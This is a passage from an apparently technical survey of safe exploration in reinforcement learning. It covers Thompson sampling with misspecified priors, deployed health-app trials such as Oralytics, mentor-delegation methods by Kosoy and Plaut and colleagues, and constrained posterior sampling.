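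Their proof rests on the fact that, if the true model is on the agent's list, the expected value of 1 divided by that model's posterior probability stays constant over time, however the agent chooses its actions. This also means that the true model's probability has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value. If the true model is the one that warns of a danger, a designer who gives it a prior of 10% can expect its probability to stay above 0.1% in at least 99% of runs. The agent is therefore unlikely to forget the warning, but it may still draw a different model in the meantime.

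### Short runs with a slightly wrong prior

A prior that gives the truth a small probability, known as a grain of truth, is sufficient in the long run but guarantees little about short runs. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a news website that may get to recommend only a few articles before a visitor leaves.

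They compare two copies of Thompson sampling in environments drawn from some distribution. One copy uses that distribution as its prior and the other uses a wrong one. The distance between the priors is their total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Over H steps, the expected total rewards differ by at most

2H² × TV × B,

where B here stands for the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions.

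The proof starts from the fact that conditioning on data at most doubles, on average, the distance between the two priors. The two copies therefore choose differently with probability at most 2 × TV at each step, and the distributions of their full runs differ by at most 2H × TV. When the runs differ, the loss is at most B on each of the H steps, which gives the bound its second factor of H.

For irreversible mistakes, the intermediate result is more useful than the final one, because a limit on how far two distributions differ also limits the difference in the probability of any event, including a disaster. Simchowitz and colleagues state that their analysis carries over to general sequential problems in which actions affect later states. If Thompson sampling with the right prior has a 1% chance of disaster in 1,000 steps, an error of one in 100,000 in the prior raises this to at most 3%.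 In the earlier trap, where the rival had a prior of 0.001, the limit is 2% after ten draws and the actual chance of entry is 1%. By 1,000 draws, the limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

In general, the bound is informative only if the error in the prior, measured in total variation distance (TV), is smaller than 1/(2H), where H is the number of decisions. An agent that makes 450 decisions needs a prior within about 0.1% of the right one. No general bound can be much better, because for some priors, when there are more actions than decisions, the actual loss is of order H² × TV.

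Designers can estimate a prior from earlier users. For rewards that are either success or failure, Simchowitz and colleagues give a method that needs on the order of A²/TV² past users, up to a logarithmic factor and a constant, where A is the number of actions and TV is the allowed error in the prior, measured in total variation distance. With two actions and the accuracy that 450 decisions require, that is more than three million people.

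The worst case may be rare in practice. In one simulation with six actions and ten steps per user, an agent that had learned both the average rewards and their correlations from 5,000 earlier users did nearly as well as an agent with the right prior. An agent that had learned only the averages did better than one with an uninformed prior, but its performance levelled off well below that of the first two.

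### When no candidate model is right

All these results assume that the prior includes the true model. If it does not, the posterior concentrates on the model that best predicts the agent's data, which is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth under the policies the agent follows.

Suppose the controller for the earlier server, which breaks once in 10,000 steps of fast service, has only two models, both wrong. The first has the right arrival rate but puts the breakdown risk at one in 100,000. The second has the right breakdown risk but puts the arrival rate at 0.55 instead of 0.6. Because arrivals are frequent and breakdowns are rare, the evidence favours the first model by about 0.005 nats per step. Within 3,000 steps, the odds in its favour are typically a million to one.

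From then on the controller uses fast service whenever the queue is long, and breaks the server about once in every 10,000 such steps for as long as it runs. The second model would have kept it on slow service, which is the right policy. More data only raise the probability the controller assigns to the first model, which leads to the wrong policy. A designer who tested both models on past data and kept the one that predicted better would also choose the first.

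The number of wrong actions now grows in proportion to T. Theorem 1 does not apply because, once k is large enough, neither model is in the set of near-indistinguishable models, so the set has zero prior probability. Omitting the true model can still be harmless, as it apparently was in Gopalan and Mannor's queue simulation. That depends on whether the nearest remaining model recommends a similar policy, which the agent may not be able to determine from its own data.

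### An environment that changes

Theorem 1 also assumes a fixed environment. Suppose packets arrive at the quiet rate of 0.2 for the first 10,000 steps and then at the busy rate of 0.6. By the time of the change, the controller has collected about 3,350 units of evidence for the quiet model. Each later step yields about 0.38 units against it, so the controller needs about 8,800 steps to return to even odds and loses about 34,000 units of reward during those steps. If the quiet period had lasted a million steps, returning to even odds would take nearly 900,000 steps. A controller switched on at the change would need about 18 steps to reach odds of a thousand to one in favor of the busy model.

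The agent is therefore slowest to react when it has the longest record of safe operation. It can discard old data to react faster, but then it loses its evidence against confusing models. The delivery robot needed about 9,800 trips through the car park to reject an optimistic accident rate. If it discards the data from those trips, it has to repeat them, and its collisions continue at a steady rate.

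Delayed feedback has a milder effect. Until a result arrives, the agent keeps making decisions from the old posterior, so a delay adds roughly the mistakes it would make in that time. Gopalan and Mannor left delayed feedback to future work. This gap is serious when harms take months to appear, because an agent that serves many people at once can make thousands of decisions before it observes the first harm.

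### Thompson sampling in health trials

Some of the best-documented deployments of Thompson sampling are phone apps in health research, in which the agent decides several times a day whether to send a person a message. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, describe three such systems from their own trials. Oralytics and HeartSteps use forms of Thompson sampling, and MiWaves also learns by updating a Bayesian posterior.

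| System | Aim | Decisions per day | Days per person | Decisions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Better tooth brushing | 2 | 70 | 140 |
| MiWaves | Less cannabis use | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| HeartSteps (second version) | More physical activity | 5 | 90 | 450 |

Oralytics is the best documented of these deployments. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report on 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles who took part between September 2023 and July 2024. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors. An hour before the person's usual brushing time, the algorithm chose whether to send an encouraging prompt, based on the time of day, the past week's brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before.

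Gopalan and Mannor assume exact draws from the posterior and mention only in a footnote that designers can use approximate sampling when exact sampling is unavailable. The trial teams got exact posteriors by choosing very simple models. Oralytics used a linear model with normally distributed noise, for which a formula gives the posterior directly. The MiWaves team made a similar choice because more complex methods might fail to converge, and nobody could adjust the algorithm by hand during a registered trial.

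A simple model cannot be exactly right. In the Oralytics data, 48% of the brushing sessions lasted zero seconds and the rest averaged 131 seconds, which no normal distribution would produce. A wrong noise distribution may do little harm if the averages are right. But the algorithm also used the same coefficients for everyone, although its designers expected people to respond differently. They judged that 140 decisions were too few to learn about each person separately. In simulations built from the trial data, brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models. For the quarter of participants who brushed least, the difference was within the margin of error.

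A language model can imitate the same cycle in words by writing down a guess about its environment, acting on it and revising it after seeing the result. Nobody can write out the prior behind such guesses, so a designer cannot calculate how much probability that prior gives to models near the truth. The revisions also need not follow Bayes' rule.

The second HeartSteps trial enrolled people with blood pressure in the range of early hypertension. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), the team formed its prior from a first trial, in which 37 healthy, inactive adults used the app for 42 days. This was sensible because no better data existed, but the prior is far less accurate than the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues would require for 450 decisions.

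The published Oralytics prior predicted that a prompt would add about 53 seconds of brushing for a person who had opened the app the day before, and would have no effect for one who had not. For someone who had opened the app, brushed for almost the recommended time and received prompts at 45% of recent opportunities, the prior implies an 82% chance that a morning prompt would help. But by the end of the trial, the algorithm had learned that prompts in this situation were ineffective.

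The designers estimated the noise well. They assumed a variance of 3,878, and the variance of each participant's brushing times averaged 3,883. Some of that variation comes from the participant's situation rather than from noise, so the assumed variance was, if anything, slightly high. Overestimating noise is safer, because bandit algorithms that underestimate it have a much heavier regret tail.

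*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) calls the Oralytics method smooth posterior sampling. Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt with probability equal to the posterior probability that prompting is better. Oralytics replaced the yes-or-no comparison in this rule with a smooth curve so that the probabilities would be similar if the trial were repeated.

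The Oralytics and MiWaves teams also checked that the probability of a prompt stayed within fixed limits. Such limits keep the data useful for later analysis, but they rule out a logarithmic regret bound. If the limits were 20% and 80%, the agent would take the action it considers worse in at least a fifth of its decisions, or 28 out of 140, no matter how much it had learned.

Oralytics updated its posterior once a week. With about two dozen people in the trial at a time, it made more than 300 decisions between updates. Some data arrived late because a participant had not docked the toothbrush properly or had lost the connection. Other data never arrived because the toothbrush had no storage of its own. In one HeartSteps deployment, the algorithm filled in missing step counts with estimates. The system later overwrote these estimates with the real counts without keeping a record of them,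 so researchers could not reconstruct why the algorithm had made certain decisions.

The theorem takes the reward function as given. In MiWaves, the reward was how much people engaged with the app and its messages, but the purpose was to reduce cannabis use. Low regret would show that the agent had found the messages people respond to, but not that they used less cannabis.

Ghosh and colleagues report that participants, devices and social conditions change from one deployment to the next, and that lessons from one may not carry over. Teams deal with this mainly by redesigning the algorithm between trials. Within the Oralytics trial, each weekly update weighted all past data equally.

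### Did the agents learn?

A Thompson sampling agent's estimates vary by chance, so a run of good results can look like learning. Trella and colleagues tested for this with a method from *Did we personalize?* (2023). For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation, then compared the algorithm's estimates in the simulations with those from the real trial.

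Some of what the algorithm learned held up. It estimated that prompts were effective in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app, and the simulations without an effect did not reproduce this. The finding that prompts did not help engaged morning brushers also held up. But in the morning, for people who had brushed poorly, received many prompts and not opened the app, an equally persuasive upward trend was no different from what chance produced.

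Everyone in the trial received the learning algorithm, so this analysis cannot show whether it improved brushing more than a fixed schedule would have. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a much larger exercise trial that included comparison groups. Among the 7,711 people analysed, daily steps rose in the first month by 676 in the reinforcement-learning group and by 390 to 470 in the groups that received random messages, fixed messages or neither. In the second month, the increase was 490 with reinforcement learning and 290 to 350 in the other groups. These results support personalization by reinforcement learning, but they do not isolate the effect of posterior sampling.

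Newer designs emphasize collecting data before the agent takes over. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes the planned ADAPT trial, which will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks. Roughly half of them will receive messages chosen by reinforcement learning. Each person will first wear an activity tracker until it has recorded at least seven days of sufficient data. A phase of purely random messages will follow, and the agent will start to learn online only after that phase. Random messages are an efficient way to correct a poor prior, and they are acceptable because a badly timed message does little damage.

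### Failures and fallback rules

The Oralytics algorithm stopped working twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 or 24 people on each occasion. They still received prompts because every morning the system had sent each phone a schedule covering the rest of the 70 days. If the system could not build a schedule, it chose each action at random with even odds. If data were missing or malformed, it stored them but left them out of the update. Trella and colleagues had set these three rules in advance and needed all of them during the trial. Even so, an engineering fault made the data of seven of the 79 participants unusable.

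In MiWaves, which had 122 participants, the whole system ran out of memory and crashed. On the first day, the researchers removed some fraudulent participants, but the removal was not communicated to the algorithm, and it gave one person a decision meant for another. The team also fixed a bug that had made the algorithm use the wrong time of day.

Regret theory leaves out these faults because it assumes that the agent always carries out its chosen action and sees the true result. The faults did little harm here because both available actions, sending a message or not sending one, were mild, so a coin toss was a reasonable fallback. In the earlier trap example, where one of the two actions was fatal, the same fallback would have had a 50% chance of ending the run at the first database error.

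Even these agents can make irreversible mistakes. A person who receives too many prompts may start to ignore them or give up on the app, and later prompts will then have no effect. That person is in a trap, although the next participant starts afresh, like the next patient in the ECMO trial. The Oralytics reward therefore included an estimate of how a prompt now affects the person's later behaviour.

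In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) classify problems by severity. Red problems, such as an unreasonable number of prompts, are the most serious and call for immediate action. The checks found no such problem in either trial. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green problems need only documentation. The researchers expect that language models making high-stakes decisions would need further kinds of monitoring, because their output varies from one run to the next.

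In their 2026 paper, Trella and colleagues limit the yellow category, compromised learning, to technical failures such as malformed data. They exclude bad starting values and changes in the environment. If an agent's prior leaves out the true danger, or the danger appears after months of safe operation, the data still arrive on time and the updates still run correctly. The monitoring system then has no technical fault to report, so the first alert would have to come from a check on the harm itself.

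## Asking a mentor before risky actions

A monitoring system can detect harm only after it has begun, but a mentor (a person or trusted system that can choose or demonstrate an action) can help before it begins. When the agent does not know which of two actions leads to a trap, no algorithm can guarantee the right choice on its own, but one answer from someone who knows is enough. Theorists have worked out how often the agent has to ask, and what must be true of the mentor and the environment for the answers to keep it safe.

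### Posterior sampling with delegation

Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, is a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent can either act or delegate to a mentor at each step. If it delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent sees both the action and the next state.

Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes the environment and also how the mentor behaves in it. Every hypothesis has to meet two conditions. In every state, the mentor

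- never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run reward, and so never enters a trap;
- takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some fixed number ε.

Under any hypothesis, then, an action that the mentor might take is safe. The agent cannot test directly whether an action is safe without taking it, but it can learn what the mentor might do by watching. The algorithm works as follows:

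1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and plan to follow its optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check it against every surviving hypothesis. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's choice.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

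Ordinary Thompson sampling chooses actions using only the hypothesis it has drawn, so one overly optimistic draw can lead to an irreversible mistake. In the mentor-based method, the agent asks the mentor before acting if even one hypothesis it hasn't ruled out predicts a trap.

### The rule applied to a trap

In each of the two mirror-image environments, one action pays 1 per step and the other leads to a trap. The agent gives each environment a probability of one half. Whichever environment it samples, the action it would take leads to the trap in the other one, so it delegates to the mentor. The mentor takes the safe action, which it would never take in the other environment. The agent therefore knows which environment it is in after one delegation and has no regret, whereas without help every agent has linear regret in at least one of the two.

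The earlier trap with a tempting rival model, in which *a* always pays 1 and *b* is either fatal or pays 2, takes longer to resolve. Suppose both models start with a probability of one half, and the mentor would take *b* 10% of the time if the rival were true. When the agent draws the true model, it takes *a* without asking. When it draws the rival, it would take *b*, but *b* is fatal under the true model, so it delegates and the mentor takes *a*. Each time this happens, the odds in favour of the rival are multiplied by 0.9. If the threshold is 3.2%, the agent discards the rival after 33 delegations, without ever taking *b*. Ordinary Thompson sampling with the same prior would have an even chance of entering the trap on its first draw.

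If the rival is the true model, the mentor first takes *b* after ten delegations on average, which immediately refutes the model with the trap. But there is a 3% chance that the mentor takes *a* 33 times in a row. The agent then discards the true model and forgoes 1 unit per step from then on, though it remains safe.

Discarding hypotheses can also be dangerous, because the agent might discard the one that correctly predicts a trap. Averaged over the hypotheses, the chance of discarding the true one is at most (N − 1) × threshold. A lower threshold reduces this risk but leads to more delegations. Kosoy shows that each delegation yields, on average, at least on the order of ε × threshold units of information. The agent needs only log N units to identify the true hypothesis, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of log N / (ε × threshold).

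### What the rates allow

Kosoy's agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ, so the relevant length of time is H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. With the best choice of threshold, the bounds grow as

regret: H^(3/4), delegations: H^(1/4).

For a horizon of a million steps, and ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 units of regret and 32 delegations.

The constants are a serious problem, because both bounds also grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are two actions and the mentor acts optimally at least 10% of the time. With two hypotheses and the remaining constants set to 1, the regret bound guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about 500 steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon must reach about 5 × 10^13 steps. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor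 in advance.

The mentor does not have to be good at the task. Where there are no traps, a mentor who chooses actions at random meets both conditions. The agent's regret is measured against the optimal policy, so the agent can perform far better than its mentor. An earlier version of the framework, which Kosoy describes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, required the optimal action to be the mentor's most likely choice.

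Safety is a much stricter condition, since a single mistake by the mentor can violate it. Suppose each use of the queue's third setting burns out the hardware with probability 0.01, and the mentor uses it once by mistake. Most likely nothing happens. But under every hypothesis in which the setting is dangerous, the mentor would never have used it, so the agent now assigns all these hypotheses probability zero. The agent is then free to use the setting itself, and will burn out the hardware after 100 uses on average.

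The mentor also has to be safe in every state, including those the agent's own plans have produced. An engineer who runs a familiar plant safely might not recognize the dangerous actions after the agent has rebuilt half of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, acknowledged in *New paper* (2019) that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It also described extensions that Kosoy left out of her paper. In one, under certain assumptions, nobody can tamper with the agent's reward or the advice it receives. In another, the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor could not mitigate alone.

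### Learning from similar situations

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses and a finite set of states. Plaut and colleagues, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, need no such list and allow infinitely many states. Each payoff in their model is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the agent tries to keep the product of its payoffs close to the mentor's. The agent never observes these payoffs, since in practice people can see whether a disaster has happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from what the mentor does.

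If no situation ever occurs twice, the mentor's answers are useless unless they carry over to new situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization. Write π^m(s) for the mentor's action in situation s, and μ(s, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. Then for any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk of catastrophe is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 1 and the distance is 0.001, copying the mentor adds at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

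Whether this is true depends on how the designer measures distance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al.) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, however, size alone is the wrong measure, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know L or how the measure works, but it must be able to compute the distance between its current situation and those where it has already asked for help.

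This requirement is demanding. A wet road and a road covered in black ice can look almost identical on camera, although the safe speeds are very different. An agent that compares images would treat the ice as familiar and not ask the mentor. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. But they also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without it, the agent may have to match the mentor on every step, which is impossible even when the mentor's policy is fairly simple.

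### Why similarity alone is not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an example in which each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so a mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the next.

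Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 90% of the sections never contain a question, and the agent has to guess in those sections. It therefore takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action has a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. Over all these actions, the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor always avoids it.

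The number of sections must be much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than the number of steps, T. With a million sections, each error would be so harmless that the agent would have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, a suitable number of sections exists for long enough runs. The agent's worst-case regret then approaches 1, the largest possible value, even if the agent knows all the situations in advance.

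### Mentors whose policy is learnable

The negative result depends on a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern. A driver who brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than a certain distance is much easier to learn, because only one number is unknown. The VC dimension measures how hard a class of policies is to learn. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the braking rule and 10,000 for the example with 10,000 sections.

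Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can succeed if it knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains the mentor's policy and the situations do not concentrate too much in any small region. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, their theorem requires a stricter condition that even the braking rule does not meet.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. At each step it draws a policy according to these weights, much as Thompson sampling draws a model. The weights limit how often the agent acts wrongly. The algorithm then checks whether the mentor has ever taken the proposed action in a nearby situation and, if not, asks before acting. This check limits how risky any one wrong action can be.

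Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the regret after T steps falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions, or separate quantities needed to describe a situation. Ignoring those factors, one dimension and a million steps give an extra 1% chance of catastrophe and 100,000 questions.

Regret is always measured against the mentor, so low regret does not mean the agent is safe if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe during the run. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, which may not be true of a driver who gets tired during a long shift.

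### High reward in an irreversible environment

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. Plaut and colleagues therefore add ordinary rewards in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The environment is an MDP with possible traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then act separately.

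The proof converts one kind of guarantee into another in three steps:

1. Start with an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor when it sees every answer, and let it see only a random sample of the answers.
2. Add the check for unfamiliar states, which turns a limit on the number of wrong predictions into a limit on the chance of catastrophe.
3. Show that any algorithm with such a limit, in every environment of the class, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

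With one-dimensional states, L equal to 1 and a million steps, the agent asks the mentor about 32,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. It treats a state as familiar if it is within 0.001 of one it has already asked about. It makes about 32 mistakes, each of which shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.001 compared with the mentor. Together, they shift the probabilities of the agent's state at any step by at most 0.032. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 0.032 reward per step, or 32,000 over the whole run.

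Most of this loss comes from being in worse states than the mentor. Much less comes from acting worse than the mentor would in the same states. The same split appeared in the discussion of recoverability, but here we don't need to assume recoverability.

The regret bound therefore limits the risk of traps. Suppose that in a run of T steps the mentor receives the maximum reward of 1 on every step, and an agent in a trap receives 0. An agent that is in the trap by the halfway point loses at least T/2 in reward, so the chance of this is at most the expected regret divided by T/2. With the logarithm included and the other constants set to 1, this limit is 94% for a run of a million steps, 24% for a billion and 6% for a trillion. The regret grows much faster than log T, and the guarantee is weak in short runs. But unlike a logarithmic bound on the number of wrong actions, it does limit irreversible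 mistakes, because the agent is still compared with the mentor after falling into a trap. It gives little protection against harms that barely affect the reward.

### Why the rate worsens with dimension

In the theorem for MDPs with traps, regret and the number of questions to the mentor both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state space, up to constants and, for regret, logarithms. The exponent approaches 1 as n increases. To have an earlier answer within about 0.1 of every point, the agent needs roughly 10 answers on a line, 100 on a square and 10 billion in ten dimensions. The algorithm compensates by counting more distant states as familiar in higher dimensions. In a run of a million steps, it treats a state as familiar if it is within 0.001 of an earlier answer in one dimension, or within 0.28 in ten.

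| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | 1 billion steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10^44 |

These figures leave out constants, which can also be large. The bound on the number of questions includes the greatest distance between visited states raised to the nth power, so doubling this distance in ten dimensions multiplies that part of the bound by 1,024.

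Even a sublinear number of questions can be more than anyone can answer. With five dimensions, the agent asks about 316,000 questions in a million steps. Answering them at ten seconds each would take the mentor nearly 900 hours. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are barely sublinear when there are many dimensions, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that data recorded before deployment could greatly reduce the number of questions.

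Kosoy's bounds do not have this dependence on dimension because they need no measure of similarity, but they require a finite set of states and a finite list of hypotheses. Her agent can also surpass its mentor, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that theirs does nearly as well.

### An agent that leaves exploration to its mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, called Mentee, in response to their own theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee keeps probabilities over all computable environments and over the mentor's possible policies. When it acts alone, it maximizes expected reward under these beliefs. It explores only by deferring to the mentor, with probability

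β = Σ_m Σ_{k<m} 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × V(m, k)}.

V(m, k) is how much the agent expected, k steps ago, to learn from m steps under the mentor's control, measured by how far its beliefs would move. The constant η sets how readily it defers. The sum covers periods of every length because the agent can learn some facts only after a long sequence of actions. Including expectations from k steps ago makes Mentee likely to continue a period of deferral it has begun.

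Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn. If its probability of deferring to the mentor stayed above some fixed value, it would gain information without limit, which is impossible. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability tends to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided that it does not plan further and further ahead as time passes.

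Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and three agents that explore on their own, including Thompson sampling. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

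The theorem guarantees less safety than this result might suggest, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore still satisfies it. Cohen and colleagues state that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still destroy itself while acting alone if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous action is best.

Mentee also keeps its beliefs about the environment separate from those about the mentor. When the mentor walks around a cell, Mentee learns about the mentor's habits but not about what the cell contains, but Kosoy's agent would take the avoidance as evidence of danger. In the grid experiment, Mentee's prior gave each cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap. That was probably enough to keep it out of cells the mentor had not visited, though a more optimistic prior might not have been.

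### When no mentor can answer in time

In all these models, the environment does not change while the mentor answers, and none of the theorems covers delays in getting help. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the five seconds that a backup driver might need to understand the situation. To get help in time, the car would have to recognize an unfamiliar situation before reaching it, or slow down whenever it was unsure.

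Liaw and Plaut add that it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor, and that an agent may have to stay safe until help arrives. Their agent has no mentor but can abstain, which always gives a reward of zero. If it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in familiar conditions. The reward for acting is at most 1, can be arbitrarily negative, and changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

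In this setting, trying an action just to see what happens can be disastrous. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the distance from familiar conditions. At a distance of 0.5 the policy earns 0.5, but at a distance of 1,000 it loses 999. If very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first step has infinite expected regret. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore acts only within a trusted region around familiar conditions, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows that acting is harmful.

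Caution cannot help an agent if every situation is far from familiar ones. Suppose the agent runs for a million steps, always at a distance of a million from anything familiar, and acting either earns 1 per step or loses 999,999 each time. Abstaining throughout forgoes a million units in the first case, and a single attempt loses almost as much in the second. An agent that always abstains never learns which case it is in, but a mentor who knows could tell it with a single answer.

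Also, abstaining only helps if doing nothing is safe. A parked delivery robot can wait indefinitely, but a car in fast traffic cannot, and stopping suddenly may be its most dangerous option.

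## Safety constraints added to posterior sampling

A designer who cannot provide a mentor can instead add a constraint that the agent must respect while it learns. The constraint limits a quantity separate from the reward, such as the load on a motor or the chance of a collision, so it can cover harms the reward leaves out. But researchers use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength.

### Three guarantees called safe

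Suppose a robot's arm has a load limit of 10 units. Over a million steps, the robot exceeds the limit 100 times, by 5 units each time, and each overload has a 1% chance of permanently breaking the arm.

| Guarantee | What it requires here | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total violation grows slowly | The excess adds up to at most √T, or 1,000 units | Met: the total is 500 |
| Every step satisfies the constraint | The load never exceeds 10 units | Broken 100 times |
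| The chance of failure stays below p | The arm breaks with a probability of at most 5% | Broken: the probability is 63% |

A constraint that only caps the risk of a breakage at, for example, 0.1% per step can still allow a high chance of failure over a long run, because the risk adds up.

### A limit on the long-run average

In a constrained MDP, each action has several costs. The agent tries to minimize the long-run average of one of them, c₀, while keeping the average of every other cost cᵢ at or below a limit τᵢ. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can find the best policy by linear programming. The unknowns are the shares of time μ(s, a) that it spends in state s taking action a, and the problem is to

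minimize Σ μ(s, a) c₀(s, a) subject to Σ μ(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ τᵢ for every i.

Further conditions make the shares add up to one and agree with the transition probabilities. The best policy may choose some actions at random. For example, if the queue's controller is allowed to use fast service at most 30% of the time, it might have to choose randomly between fast and slow service in one of the states.

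*Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) presents PSConRL, a posterior sampling algorithm for this problem. PSConRL draws a model, solves the linear program for it and follows the resulting policy for an episode. But the drawn model may have no policy that meets the constraints, even if the real environment has one.

An earlier algorithm ignored the limits whenever it sampled a model in which they couldn't be met. Provodin and colleagues show how that can fail, using an example with two states. In the first state, the agent earns a reward but also incurs a cost. One action keeps it there, and the other moves it to the second state with a probability of 0.9, which the agent doesn't know. The limit is so tight that it can't be met in any model where this probability is lower. When the earlier algorithm samples such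 a model, it ignores the limit and stays in the first state for the reward. Staying gives it no evidence about the other action, so it keeps underestimating the probability and exceeding the limit.

PSConRL instead heads for the state it has visited least, by what appears to be the quickest route. It learns the transition probabilities this way, and its draws eventually have solutions. The route ignores the safety limits, however, so the agent explores unprotected. The average number of exploration steps is bounded by about 2DS√(AT), where D is the diameter, the longest average time that the quickest policy needs between any two states. With S = 10 states, A = 2 actions, D = 20 and T = 1 million steps, the bound is about 566,000 exploration steps.

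For each cost, the Bayesian regret of PSConRL is at most on the order of DS√(AT log(AT)). This bound applies only to long runs, so if some policy keeps every cost at least 0.1 below its limit, the run in this example must last roughly 4 × 10^14 steps, ignoring constants.

The published definition of regret counts only the steps on which a cost exceeds its limit. But the proof sketch sums the differences between cost and limit over all steps, so steps below the limit cancel steps above it. Without this cancellation, the bound would not hold in general. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and the cost alternates between 0 and 1, the average cost equals the limit, but the excesses add up to 250,000 over a million steps.

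PSConRL doesn't need a known safe policy, but it does need a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It therefore relies on the agent's ability to recover, where other methods rely on a mentor. Provodin and colleagues compare it with C-UCRL, which in theory never violates the constraints but must be given a safe policy and the transition probabilities in advance. C-UCRL's regret bound grows as T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T. In simulations of a Mars rover on a grid, PSConRL violated the constraints about as little as C-UCRL and had lower regret. In a harder grid problem, C-UCRL's regret grew almost linearly with time.

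### Keeping every round safe

If a safety constraint must hold in every round, the agent needs to know at least one safe action at the start. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, study a bandit in which each action x is a list of d numbers. The average reward is x·θ, the sum of these numbers weighted by unknown values θ. The constraint is x·μ ≤ C, where C is a known positive limit and μ is also unknown. After each action, the agent receives noisy measurements of x·θ and x·μ.

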